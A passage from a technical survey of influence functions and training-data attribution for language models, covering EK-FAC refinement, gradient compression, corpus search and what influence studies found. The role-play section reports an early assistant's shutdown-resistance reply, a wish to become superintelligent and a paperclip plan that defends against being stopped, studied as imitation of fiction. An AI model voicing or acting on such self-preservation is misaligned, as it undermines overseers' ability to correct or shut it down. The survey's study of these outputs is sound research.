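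The size of an error does not reliably predict how much it lowers LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian contributed only 4% of the error but 72% of the loss in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, both shares were small. The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues did contribute most of the error in most settings, but they contributed only 18% to 46% of the loss in LDS across all the networks tested.

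The percentages don't show how much quality was lost in total, which varied a lot. The five methods performed similarly as training approached convergence, so the 39% in the last column is a share of a fairly small gap.

The result after 10 epochs also casts some doubt on the usual advice to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian when training stops early. This may be because the comparison didn't use damping. Hong and colleagues discarded every direction with curvature smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude and did not test other cut-offs. They also warn that the measurements for short training runs and deep networks are rather uncertain.

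The share of the loss in LDS that came from ignoring curvature between layers rose with depth, from 9% in networks with one hidden layer to 25% with four and 26% with eight. Language models have dozens of layers, which suggests that ignoring this curvature could reduce accuracy more for them. But Hong and colleagues cite a proof that the curvature between blocks becomes relatively small as the number of classes grows, and a language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens. The proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer at the start of training, and the experiments had only ten classes, so neither establishes how much this curvature matters in language models.

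Sindlinger and colleagues tested curvature corrections on language models, though they checked the content of the top-ranked sentences and not whether the scores predicted the results of retraining. Both methods that correct for curvature beat gradient similarity. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues brought no clear improvement, so they left that step out. They also compressed the gradients before computing K-FAC, so the result may not carry over to the full-size version that Grosse and colleagues used. In this test, correcting for curvature at all seems to matter more than the exact form of the correction.

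### Refining EK-FAC by iteration

EK-FAC gives a fast answer with no simple way to improve it, while LiSSA is slow but can in principle reach the exact answer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. Each step checks how far the current estimate $s_k$ is from solving the system of equations, and uses EK-FAC to decide how to correct it:

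$$s_{k+1}=s_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,s_k-g_q\right].$$

Here $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a random batch, $g_q$ is the query gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ are damping constants. If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha=1$ and equal damping constants, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

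In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, LiSSA needed about 460 steps. If EK-FAC estimates these curvatures as 80 and 1.25, its answer is 25% too large in the steep direction and 20% too small in the flat one. Without damping or random batches, each further step of size 1 multiplies these errors by −0.25 and 0.2, so both are below 1% after four steps, counting the initial EK-FAC answer as the first. EK-FAC rescales the two directions so that their curvatures are nearly equal, which removes LiSSA's main difficulty.

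In practice, runs use random batches and smaller steps. Wang and colleagues compared the new algorithm with ordinary LiSSA-style iteration. With a step size of 0.01 on every data set, the new algorithm usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The best step size for ordinary iteration varied between 0.01 and 1, and the quality of its scores was very sensitive to this choice.

Wang and colleagues then measured the LDS on two regression tasks, three image datasets and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. For each task they used 100 queries and 100 random subsets, each with half the training data, which for GPT-2 meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. Refining the EK-FAC solution improved the LDS in almost every setting, and in many the LDS reached about 0.5. Averaging the scores from several models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. In most settings, the refinement also improved SOURCE,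 the method that divides a training run into segments.

The improvement was largest for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with the refined scores averaged over several models. Averaging explains part of this increase. Language models probably have less to gain, because EK-FAC makes further assumptions for convolutional layers about how gradients vary across an image.

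Wang and colleagues kept the damping fixed within each setting, so only the accuracy of the solution changed, not the target of the calculation. More accurate solutions predicted retraining better, which counts against the idea that the influence formula is the wrong problem to solve. However, the LDS is an easier test than removing one example, because half of the data changes at once and the 100 subsets give the method many chances to get the broad ordering right.

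The refinement takes up to a few hundred steps per query, and each step needs a Hessian-vector product. This requires little computation compared with calculating a gradient for every training text, but it accounts for a larger part of the total when many queries share those gradients.

### Why the flat directions matter

Wang and colleagues also examined the source of the improvement. Stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ works like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$, so it mainly reduces the weight on flat directions. A short training run has a similar effect.

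To see whether this affects attribution, they used EK-FAC's eigenvalues to sort the directions by curvature in networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They then recomputed the scores using only directions with a curvature above 0.1, above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. The LDS was clearly lower when they kept only the steep directions. It also kept rising during the calculation after the steep directions had converged, while the flatter ones were still converging. The damping was only 0.0001, so the experiment shows what flat directions can contribute when the damping is too small to suppress them.

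This is a problem for methods that keep only the directions with the highest curvature, such as Arnoldi iteration. Arnoldi iteration repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian and uses the results to estimate the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Projecting each gradient onto these eigenvectors reduces it to a short list of numbers, and applying the inverse Hessian then only requires dividing each number by the corresponding eigenvalue. Schioppa and colleagues applied the method in 2022 to vision transformers with 300 million parameters, the largest models studied with influence functions up to then, according to Grosse and colleagues.

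But this method discards the directions with low curvature, which the influence formula weights most. In the valley, the training gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) had scores of 0.06 and 2 for the query gradient (3, 1). Keeping only the steep direction leaves the first score at 0.06 but reduces the second to zero, which reverses the ranking.

DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2023 for models in which only a small number of added parameters are trained, is another way to avoid inverting a large matrix. It inverts each training example's damped curvature matrix and then averages the inverses, whereas the correct calculation averages the curvature over the examples first and then inverts the average. DataInf's order takes little compute because there is a simple formula for the inverse of a damped curvature matrix built from a single gradient.

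Inverting the average curvature gives the same result as averaging the inverses only if all the examples have the same curvature. Suppose one example has a curvature of 2, another has 0, and the damping is 0.1. Inverting the average gives $1/1.1\approx0.91$, while averaging the inverses gives $(1/2.1+1/0.1)/2\approx5.2$. The second example contributes almost all of the 5.2, even though its curvature is zero. Heavier damping reduces the error but moves the scores towards the gradient dot product.

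## Searching the training corpus

With EK-FAC, the inverse-Hessian-vector product takes little compute, but scoring a training sequence also requires that sequence's gradient. Computing the gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, which is most of the computation in a training step. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus for one query therefore takes about as much compute as training on it once. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that such a pass over the corpus often costs more than a million dollars.

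### Filtering by shared words

Grosse and colleagues' simplest way to reduce this cost was to compute gradients for only 10,000 sequences per query. They chose the sequences with TF-IDF, using a variant of BM25 that adds up a weight for each token of the query that also occurs in the sequence. If $c$ of the $C$ sequences in the corpus contain a token, its weight is

$$\log\left(\frac{C-c+0.5}{c+0.5}+1\right).$$

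In a corpus of 10 million sequences, a token that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and one that occurs in 100 has a weight of 11.5. Sharing one such rare token with the query therefore counts as much as sharing about 17 of the common ones.

This filter biases the results towards texts that share words with the query. A story about a robot that hides its off switch might influence the shutdown reply, but if it uses few of the same words, it never gets a score. Grosse and colleagues point out that this hides some of the most interesting cases, where a model generalises between texts related only at an abstract level. The filter also makes queries hard to compare. If two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have learned them from different texts, or the filter may have picked different candidates.

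### Sharing one pass among many queries

The alternative is to search unfiltered text but use each training gradient for many queries before discarding it. This works because a training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query. If 100 queries share a pass, computing the training gradients takes 1% as much computation per query as it would with a separate pass for each.

Memory limits the search because each query needs a vector with one number for every parameter that the scores cover, and only a handful of these vectors fit at once. Saving the gradients to disk didn't help Grosse and colleagues, because loading them took longer than recomputing them.

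Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query vectors. A layer's gradient is the sum of one outer product per token, so a short query's gradient has low rank, meaning it is exactly the sum of a few outer products. Applying EK-FAC's inverse can raise the rank, but the result stays close to a low-rank matrix. They stored a rank-32 approximation, which takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory, and in tests on the 52-billion-parameter model the compression hardly changed the scores.

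Even so, they searched only a sample of the corpus. They scanned 5 million random sequences and used the scores to estimate how many they would need to scan to find ten that scored as high as the filter's top ten. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, so they scanned at least 10 million sequences in later experiments, or about 5 billion tokens at 512 tokens per sequence.

### Random projection and TRAK

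Query batching works only if researchers know all the queries before the pass begins. Any later query requires another pass. Storing the training gradients would avoid the extra pass, but at two bytes per number, one gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes 2 GB, and ten million of them would take 20 petabytes.

Random projection shrinks each gradient $g$ before storage by multiplying it by a matrix $P$ of random numbers, which has $k$ rows and one column per parameter. Each of the $k$ stored numbers is the dot product of $g$ with one row of $P$. If the entries of $P$ are suitably scaled, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average, and a larger $k$ reduces the random error. With $k=4{,}096$, each projected gradient takes 8 KB, and ten million take 82 GB.

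The curvature matrix shrinks too, to $k$ rows and $k$ columns, so one can invert it directly. The score becomes

$$(Pg_q)^\top(PHP^\top)^{-1}(Pg_m).$$

This score differs from the original by more than added noise, because the curvature is inverted after the projection has mixed steep and flat directions. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, the query gradient (3, 1) gives a score of 0.06 for training gradient A, (2, 0), and 2 for B, (0, 2). If we keep only the projection onto (1, 1), both get a score of 0.079. With (1, −1) instead, A gets 0.040 and B gets −0.040. Keeping one number out of two is an extreme case, but it shows how steep directions can obscure a gradient's contribution in flat ones.

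Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, used random projection to treat a network as a much simpler model. Near the trained parameters, the network's output is roughly linear in the parameters, so the network behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of that output. TRAK projects these features and then applies the known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives a compact version, which for training example $i$ is

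$$\phi(z_q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

Here $\phi$ is the projected gradient of the output, $\Phi$ is the table of projected gradients for all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example $i$. The output is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ because this is exactly linear in the parameters of a logistic regression. The full formula also includes the leverage correction, $1/(1-h_i)$, but Park and colleagues found that dropping it did not make the scores less predictive.

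TRAK uses a handful of trained models, while datamodels are scores fitted directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. Park and colleagues report that TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models as well as datamodels did on an image task and a language task, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. The largest language model in their experiments had 300 million parameters.

TRAK is hard to scale because its projection matrix is so large. For a model with 8 billion parameters and $k$ of about 4,000, the matrix takes up 128 TB. A special program can generate its entries as needed, but multiplying by the matrix usually takes more computation than computing the gradient. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on a processor with 80 GB.

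### LoGra

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids the huge matrix by projecting the two parts of a layer's gradient separately. These are the activations $a_t$ and output gradients $g_t$ that K-FAC also uses. Given a small random matrix for each,

$$P_o\left(\sum_t g_ta_t^\top\right)P_i^\top=\sum_t(P_og_t)(P_ia_t)^\top.$$

The right-hand side can be computed without the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices with 64 rows each produce a 64-by-64 result, or 4,096 numbers. The two matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, whereas an ordinary projection of the same layer to 4,096 numbers needs 69 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra's projection matrices take up about 1 GB instead of 128 TB.

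Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. They compared it with EK-FAC on one A100 GPU.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of query and training sequence scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
| Memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |

The reported 6,500-fold speedup comes from the first row. At these speeds, scoring the billion tokens for 256 queries takes EK-FAC 11,300 hours and LoGra less than two. But LoGra first has to compute and store the gradients, which takes about 59 hours at the reported rate. With those hours included, LoGra is about 190 times faster for the first 256 queries, and its advantage grows with each further batch. The EK-FAC run also handled only four queries at a time. Grosse and colleagues' rank-32 compression makes room for hundreds, so LoGra's advantage over that version would probably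 be smaller.

Disk space limited the search to a billion tokens. Choe and colleagues estimate that a petabyte would be enough for more than 100 billion. They also argue that projection needn't lose much, because damping already suppresses the flattest directions. Gradients tend to be small in those directions, so a direction's typical contribution to the score is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

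which is close to zero when the curvature $\lambda_j$ is far below the damping $\lambda$. This argument depends on the damping. Wang and colleagues used very little, and found that the flat directions improved predictions of retraining.

Choe and colleagues tried replacing the random matrices with ones that keep the steepest directions, as estimated by K-FAC. This worked better on two image tasks but not on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for the large models.

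### TrackStar

TrackStar was the first of these methods to cover a whole pretraining corpus for a model with billions of parameters. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text, and scored all 365 million of its passages, a total of 160 billion tokens. For each passage or query $z$, TrackStar computes

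$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},$$

divides the result by its length, and takes the dot product of the two vectors.

1. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ corrects for parameters whose gradients are always large. $V$ is the average squared gradient for each parameter, which the optimiser already tracks during training. The correction has to come before the projection, which mixes the parameters together.
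2. $P$ is a two-sided projection like LoGra's. (*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* had already described it in 2020.) Chang and colleagues group the 32 layers into eight blocks, treat attention and MLP weights separately, and project each of the 16 resulting groups to 4,096 numbers. That makes 65,536 numbers per passage.
3. $R$ estimates the curvature from the projected gradients, separately for each group. It is a mixture, $\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$, of one matrix computed from the queries and one computed from the training text. Here $\lambda$ is the mixing weight, not the damping.
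4. Dividing by the length keeps passages with large gradients from dominating the rankings, as RelatIF does.

When all the queries share a template, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", the most influential passages tend to resemble the template instead of the fact. The mixture in $R$ addresses this by giving less weight to the template's direction. Suppose that direction has a mean squared gradient of 100 among the queries and 1 in the training text, while the direction for a particular country has 1 in both. With $\lambda=0.9$, the mixed values are 90.1 and 1, so the template's direction gets about a ninetieth as much weight as the country's. For C4, Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.99, which reduces the weight of roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

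As a result, a passage's score depends on which other queries the researcher includes. The scores rank passages by how specifically they support one answer rather than by how large their effect is. Chang and colleagues tested the scores mainly on tracing facts.

The stored gradients take up 87 TB. Chang and colleagues used them for 5,415 factual queries. A new query requires only computing its gradient and searching the stored ones.

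### What compression and sampling can miss

Compression adds noise, which matters more as the corpus grows. Two gradients at right angles have a cosine similarity of zero, but a plain random projection to $k$ numbers typically shifts it by about $1/\sqrt k$. With 4,096 numbers, the typical error is 0.016. Suppose one passage has a true similarity of 0.05 to the query and the other 365 million have a true similarity of zero. About 250,000 of those would score above 0.05 by chance. With 65,536 numbers, the typical error is 0.004, and probably none would.

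*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes this problem theoretically for TRAK. Projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ can shrink a training example's influence on itself to about $k/d$ of its original value, while the bound on its influence on an unrelated example shrinks only to $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its original value. Keeping a hundredth of the dimensions could therefore leave a hundredth of the real influence and a tenth of the noise. If $k$ is too small, TRAK may fail to distinguish influential examples from unrelated ones.

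In Chang and colleagues' tests, accuracy began to level off at 65,536 numbers for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but was still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model. Memory limits kept them from testing larger sizes. Choe and colleagues found LoGra slightly less accurate than EK-FAC at predicting retraining on small models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.26 for uncompressed EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar on a fine-tuned GPT-2. The two methods also differ in their curvature estimates and normalisation, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

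A low score is evidence, subject to these errors, that a sequence had little influence, but a sequence's absence from the results is not evidence if the search skipped it. If the search covers a random sample of the corpus, one can estimate the chance that it missed an influential text. For example, a random 3% of a corpus has about a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 similar texts that influenced the reply, but only a 3% chance of including the text if there was just one. Searching a random sample is therefore much better for finding common types of influential text than for finding a unique source. TF-IDF filtering doesn't allow this estimate, because the sequences it leaves out differ systematically from those it keeps.

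Sindlinger and colleagues also scored only a sample of their corpus, because scoring all of it would have taken too much compute. For factual queries, they drew 5 million sentences and then added every sentence they had identified as containing the fact. This ensures that the search covers the relevant sentences, but it works only if one knows in advance what to look for.

### Software and the largest searches

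Kronfluence and Bergson are open-source packages for computing influence scores. Kronfluence (*Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*) uses K-FAC or EK-FAC for linear and convolutional layers, following Grosse and colleagues' method. It can compress gradients to low rank but doesn't store them on disk.

Bergson offers K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar, along with SOURCE and MAGIC, which follow the training run. It can store gradients for later queries or score the training text as it streams past. Streaming needs little disk space and no compression, but it requires choosing the queries in advance. For large stores, Bergson can also use an approximate search, which is faster because it doesn't compare the query with every gradient, but this can also cause it to miss sequences.

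Quirke and colleagues, who develop Bergson, measured how large a model each package could handle on one machine with eight A100s. For the gradient dot product, the limit was 72 billion parameters with Bergson and 32 billion with Kronfluence. For EK-FAC, it was 14 billion with both, because EK-FAC's matrices need several times as much memory as the model. Larger models can run on several machines.

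More recent methods compress the stored gradients further. *LoRIF* (2026) starts from a two-sided projection and stores each layer's result as a few outer products. Using a single outer product reduces a 32-by-32 matrix from 1,024 numbers to 64, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this setting. The compression also saves time, since loading stored gradients can take about 96% of the time needed to answer a query. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* reports tests on fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters.

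| Search | Model parameters | Text searched | Gradient store |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with query batching, 2023 | 52 billion | At least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens | None |
| LoGra, 2024 | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens | 3.5 TB |
| TrackStar, 2024 | 8 billion | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | 87 TB |
| LoRIF, 2026 | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Low-rank projected gradients |

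The search with the 70-billion-parameter model covered only fine-tuning data, with about a hundredth as many examples as TrackStar's search of C4. Pretraining corpora have also grown. Choe and colleagues put the size of Llama 3's corpus at 15 trillion tokens. An index of that corpus would take up about 8 petabytes at TrackStar's storage rate.

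## What influence scores found in pretrained language models

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries, including the shutdown reply, came from conversations with an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant. That assistant was larger than any of the four models and had been fine-tuned, whereas the four had only been pretrained. The scores can therefore help explain how pretraining makes such a reply possible, but not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

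The published scores are already divided by the number of training examples. A score of 1 means one extra copy of a text would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

### From shared words to shared themes

In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences for the shutdown reply all share short strings of words with it but have little to do with its meaning. One is a news article about an Israeli coalition government that, having lost its majority, "has no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence is a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal tells a human that it is sorry he can't stay. The next describes a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Other queries showed a similar change:

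| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a deal that trades helpfulness against harmlessness | A comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom" | An article on how to design an AI agent's objectives |
| A joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | A comic account of Brexit dividing island villages |
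| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about the clips on an elevator | A worked calculation of how many friends four girls have on average |
| A search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in Java with ordinary names |

Grosse and colleagues picked these texts as illustrations, and not all of them ranked first. The Java program ranked third. They left out texts whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such texts reflect errors in the method or real influence. This filter makes the lists look more sensible than the raw rankings, but they applied it to every model size, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between small and large models. For seven of the queries, crowdworkers saw only the query and the texts, and they judged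 most of the top texts relevant.

For simple factual queries, the most influential sequences changed less with model size. For the query about the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

Grosse and colleagues print scores for both models on seven queries. In all seven, the small model's text has the higher score, by a factor of 2 to 27. This could mean that the large model draws on more texts and depends less on each one. But the small model probably gives these completions a lower probability, which leaves more room for a single text to raise it.

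"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" concludes that larger models generalise more abstractly. The experiments measured which training texts would make the shutdown reply more probable if they had more weight, and the way those texts changed with model size supports the conclusion. The experiments didn't include retraining a model without the science fiction to see whether the reply became less likely. The patterns also changed so much between 810 million and 52 billion parameters that it would be risky to assume the results at 52 billion hold for the far stronger models of 2026.

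Grosse and colleagues tested generalisation between languages by translating two queries, the shutdown reply and a sentence about the composition of water, into Korean and Turkish. For each model, they took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the English query and computed their influence on the translations. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and rose with model size. So in the larger models, training on these sequences would also change the probability of the Korean and Turkish translations. The smallest model may have learned too little Korean and Turkish for anything to transfer.

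### A few strong influences and many weak ones

To see how influence spreads over the corpus, Grosse and colleagues fitted several distributions to the 500 highest scores for each query in their scan of 5 million random sequences. For most queries a power law fitted best, which means that in this upper tail

$$P(\text{score}>x)\propto x^{-(\alpha-1)}.$$

For the shutdown reply, $\alpha$ was 2.28, so about one in 19 of the sequences in the tail would score more than ten times as high as the tail's lower end. Under a normal distribution there would be practically none. (The formula printed in the paper has $-\alpha$ as the exponent, but the accompanying statement that the standard deviation is infinite is true only for the version above.)

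In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. These figures may understate the concentration, because if many of the scores are random noise around zero, counting only the positive ones inflates the total.

Even so, no single training sequence dominated. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. Suppose a completion has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Its log-probability is about −35, and an extra copy of a sequence with a score of 0.1 would raise it by only 0.1. They infer that the model learned these completions from many training texts together.

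The size of a score is a poor test for memorisation. One query was the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, which the model can complete from memory. The highest-scoring training sequence was a book review that quotes the line in full, and its score was only 0.009. The model presumably predicts the line so well already that one more copy makes little difference. A training sequence that contains a memorised text can therefore score much lower than one that is only loosely related to some other query.

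The content of the top sequences is better evidence. For six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the top sequences contained the passage itself in models of every size, so the method can find verbatim copying of texts that occur often. Grosse and colleagues then examined many of the assistant's ordinary replies, using training sequences preselected for shared words. They found no clear case of a copied sentence or a paragraph that followed a training text's flow of ideas, though they note that they could have missed subtler memorisation.

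### Influence by layer

Grosse and colleagues broke each EK-FAC influence score down by layer, then averaged the results over 50 queries and the 500 most influential sequences for each query. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed about equally.

Individual queries differed, though. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation.

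They also reranked the top 10,000 sequences using only a third of the layers at a time. One query was a reply in which the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". With only the upper layers, the top text was about business organisations that "survive and thrive" in a changing environment. With only the middle layers, the top text was an article about a robot disabling its own off switch to fetch coffee.

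Many earlier studies computed influence for only the last layer to save computation. These results suggest that doing so in a language model would miss many thematically related texts. They are weaker evidence of where the model stores knowledge, because the scores cover only the MLP weights, not attention, and the approximation itself produces the clean split between layers.

### Role-play

The assistant sometimes talked like a dangerous AI from fiction. Besides the shutdown and superintelligence replies, Grosse and colleagues studied a reply with a plan for making paperclips that included defending the factory against attempts to stop production. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequences for the superintelligence and paperclip replies were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI, while those for the shutdown reply were mostly science fiction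 about AIs that behave like living things.

None of these texts contained a sentence nearly identical to the replies. Grosse and colleagues infer that the model was imitating characters and descriptions at a fairly abstract level. They would have expected training texts about complex plans among the top sequences if the replies had come from planning towards a goal, but they saw none.

They call this weak evidence against planning, which seems right. If the model learned an ability from a great many texts, perhaps no single text would rank near the top. Planning might also depend on the attention layers, which the scores don't cover. They prefer imitation mainly because it is the simpler explanation for what they saw. That argument applies to these models' replies and wouldn't rule out planning in a model that can carry out long tasks.

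### Word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training sequences nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, they wrote new training texts about an invented fact. The new query had the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". They computed how much adding each text to the training data would influence the completion.

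| New training text | Influence on the completion |
|---|---|
| Office first, then the name, in various wordings | Consistently high |
| The same without the name | Near zero |
| The same with a change of meaning | Reduced |
| Unrelated text | Near zero |
| Name first, then the office | Much lower |
| Name first, without the office | About the same as with the office |

In the last two rows, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" still had some influence, but removing the office didn't reduce it further. The remaining influence therefore seems to come from the name as a string of tokens. Training on the text would make the model more likely to write "Pfaff" after "Zorald", but wouldn't teach it to produce the name when asked about the office. A second invented fact, that gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same pattern.

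The effect also appeared with translation. For a query with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the 100 most influential sequences also had the English first. Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages in these sequences and report that influence fell by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they print, it fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so adding the English after it raised influence only slightly.

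The paper suggests a mechanism for this effect of word order. When the office comes before the name, the lower layers process the office and the upper layers predict the name. Reversing the order swaps which layers handle each. Because the lower and upper layers have separate weights, an update that links the office and the name in one order needn't link them in the other.

This is consistent with the formula's symmetry, which applies to swapping the query and the training text, not to reordering words within a text. Symmetry implies only that if office-first training texts have little influence on name-first queries, name-first training texts also have little influence on office-first queries.

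The experiment measured a small change to a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues point out that full training might still connect the two orders in ways the scores don't reflect. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning language models on statements of the form "A is B", and found that the models failed to learn "B is A". They regard the influence results as complementary evidence. Because the two methods agree, the effect is unlikely to be only an artefact of the influence approximation.

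*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the failure to the training objective. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) proposes training on each text forwards and backwards, which doubles the number of training tokens. Training texts probably state most well-known facts in both orders, so the problem should mainly affect rare facts that nearly always appear in one order.

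### Facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues studied individual queries of many kinds. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of queries to find out whether a model solves mathematical problems by retrieving answers or by applying a method.

The researchers used two of the AI company Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, sampled evenly across pretraining. They gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. Half of the factual answers were correct. The reasoning tasks were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and finding the slope of a line through two points for both. The models solved at least 80% of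 each type of problem, though not always with sound reasoning. In one printed solution, the 7-billion-parameter model computes the correct slope of −1, then needlessly multiplies it by −1 and gives the result as −1.

The queries were completions by fine-tuned versions of the models, while the curvature and document gradients came from the pretrained versions. Ruis and colleagues therefore had to assume that fine-tuning hardly changed the relevant curvature. They also divided each score by the negative log-probability of the completion to compare long and short answers.

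First they compared how the 5 million documents scored for each pair of queries. Two slope problems with different numbers tended to have correlated scores, so a document that helped with one usually helped with the other. The same was true for three of the four combinations of model and task. For most pairs of factual queries, the scores were not correlated.

Ruis and colleagues report p-values below 0.00000004 for the correlations within a task, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.0025 would reach that level. The control queries are more informative. They looked like reasoning problems but gave the answer away, for example by stating that the slope is −22 and then asking for the slope. Their scores were mostly uncorrelated, so a similar topic and style can't explain the whole effect, though Ruis and colleagues attribute some of it to how steps are formatted in the solutions.

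They then searched for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each query, with keywords, a larger language model and a manual check. (For this search they divided the scores by the length of each document's gradient to reduce noise.)

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

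The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, which probably explains its lower figure. Some documents with the right fact were in Spanish or Portuguese.

The low figures for reasoning are informative only if the sample contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, documents outside the top 500 that contained at least one intermediate step. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three steps in total. The arithmetic results are therefore decent evidence that the model didn't rely on stored answers, but the sample may have contained hardly any stored answers for the other two tasks.

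Documents that show how to compute a slope, in code or in a formula, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points. Text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange was about ten times as common among the top documents for reasoning queries as in the training data. It was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores, so the result doesn't show that more such text would improve a model's reasoning.

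Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the information in the completion. Ruis and colleagues infer that, when reasoning, the models draw on a broad set of documents that demonstrate a procedure. But in the 35-billion-parameter model, influence was more concentrated for reasoning queries than for factual ones, with the top documents holding a larger share of the total positive influence. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, but also that the difference could be noise. For the reasoning query with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

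Another possibility is that the models do rely on specific documents for reasoning, but the sample missed them because they are so rare. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and the problems were among the simplest in mathematics. A model probably wouldn't need a rare document to multiply small numbers. The results cover only three simple tasks, however, and don't show that a model transfers a procedure from one kind of mathematics to another.

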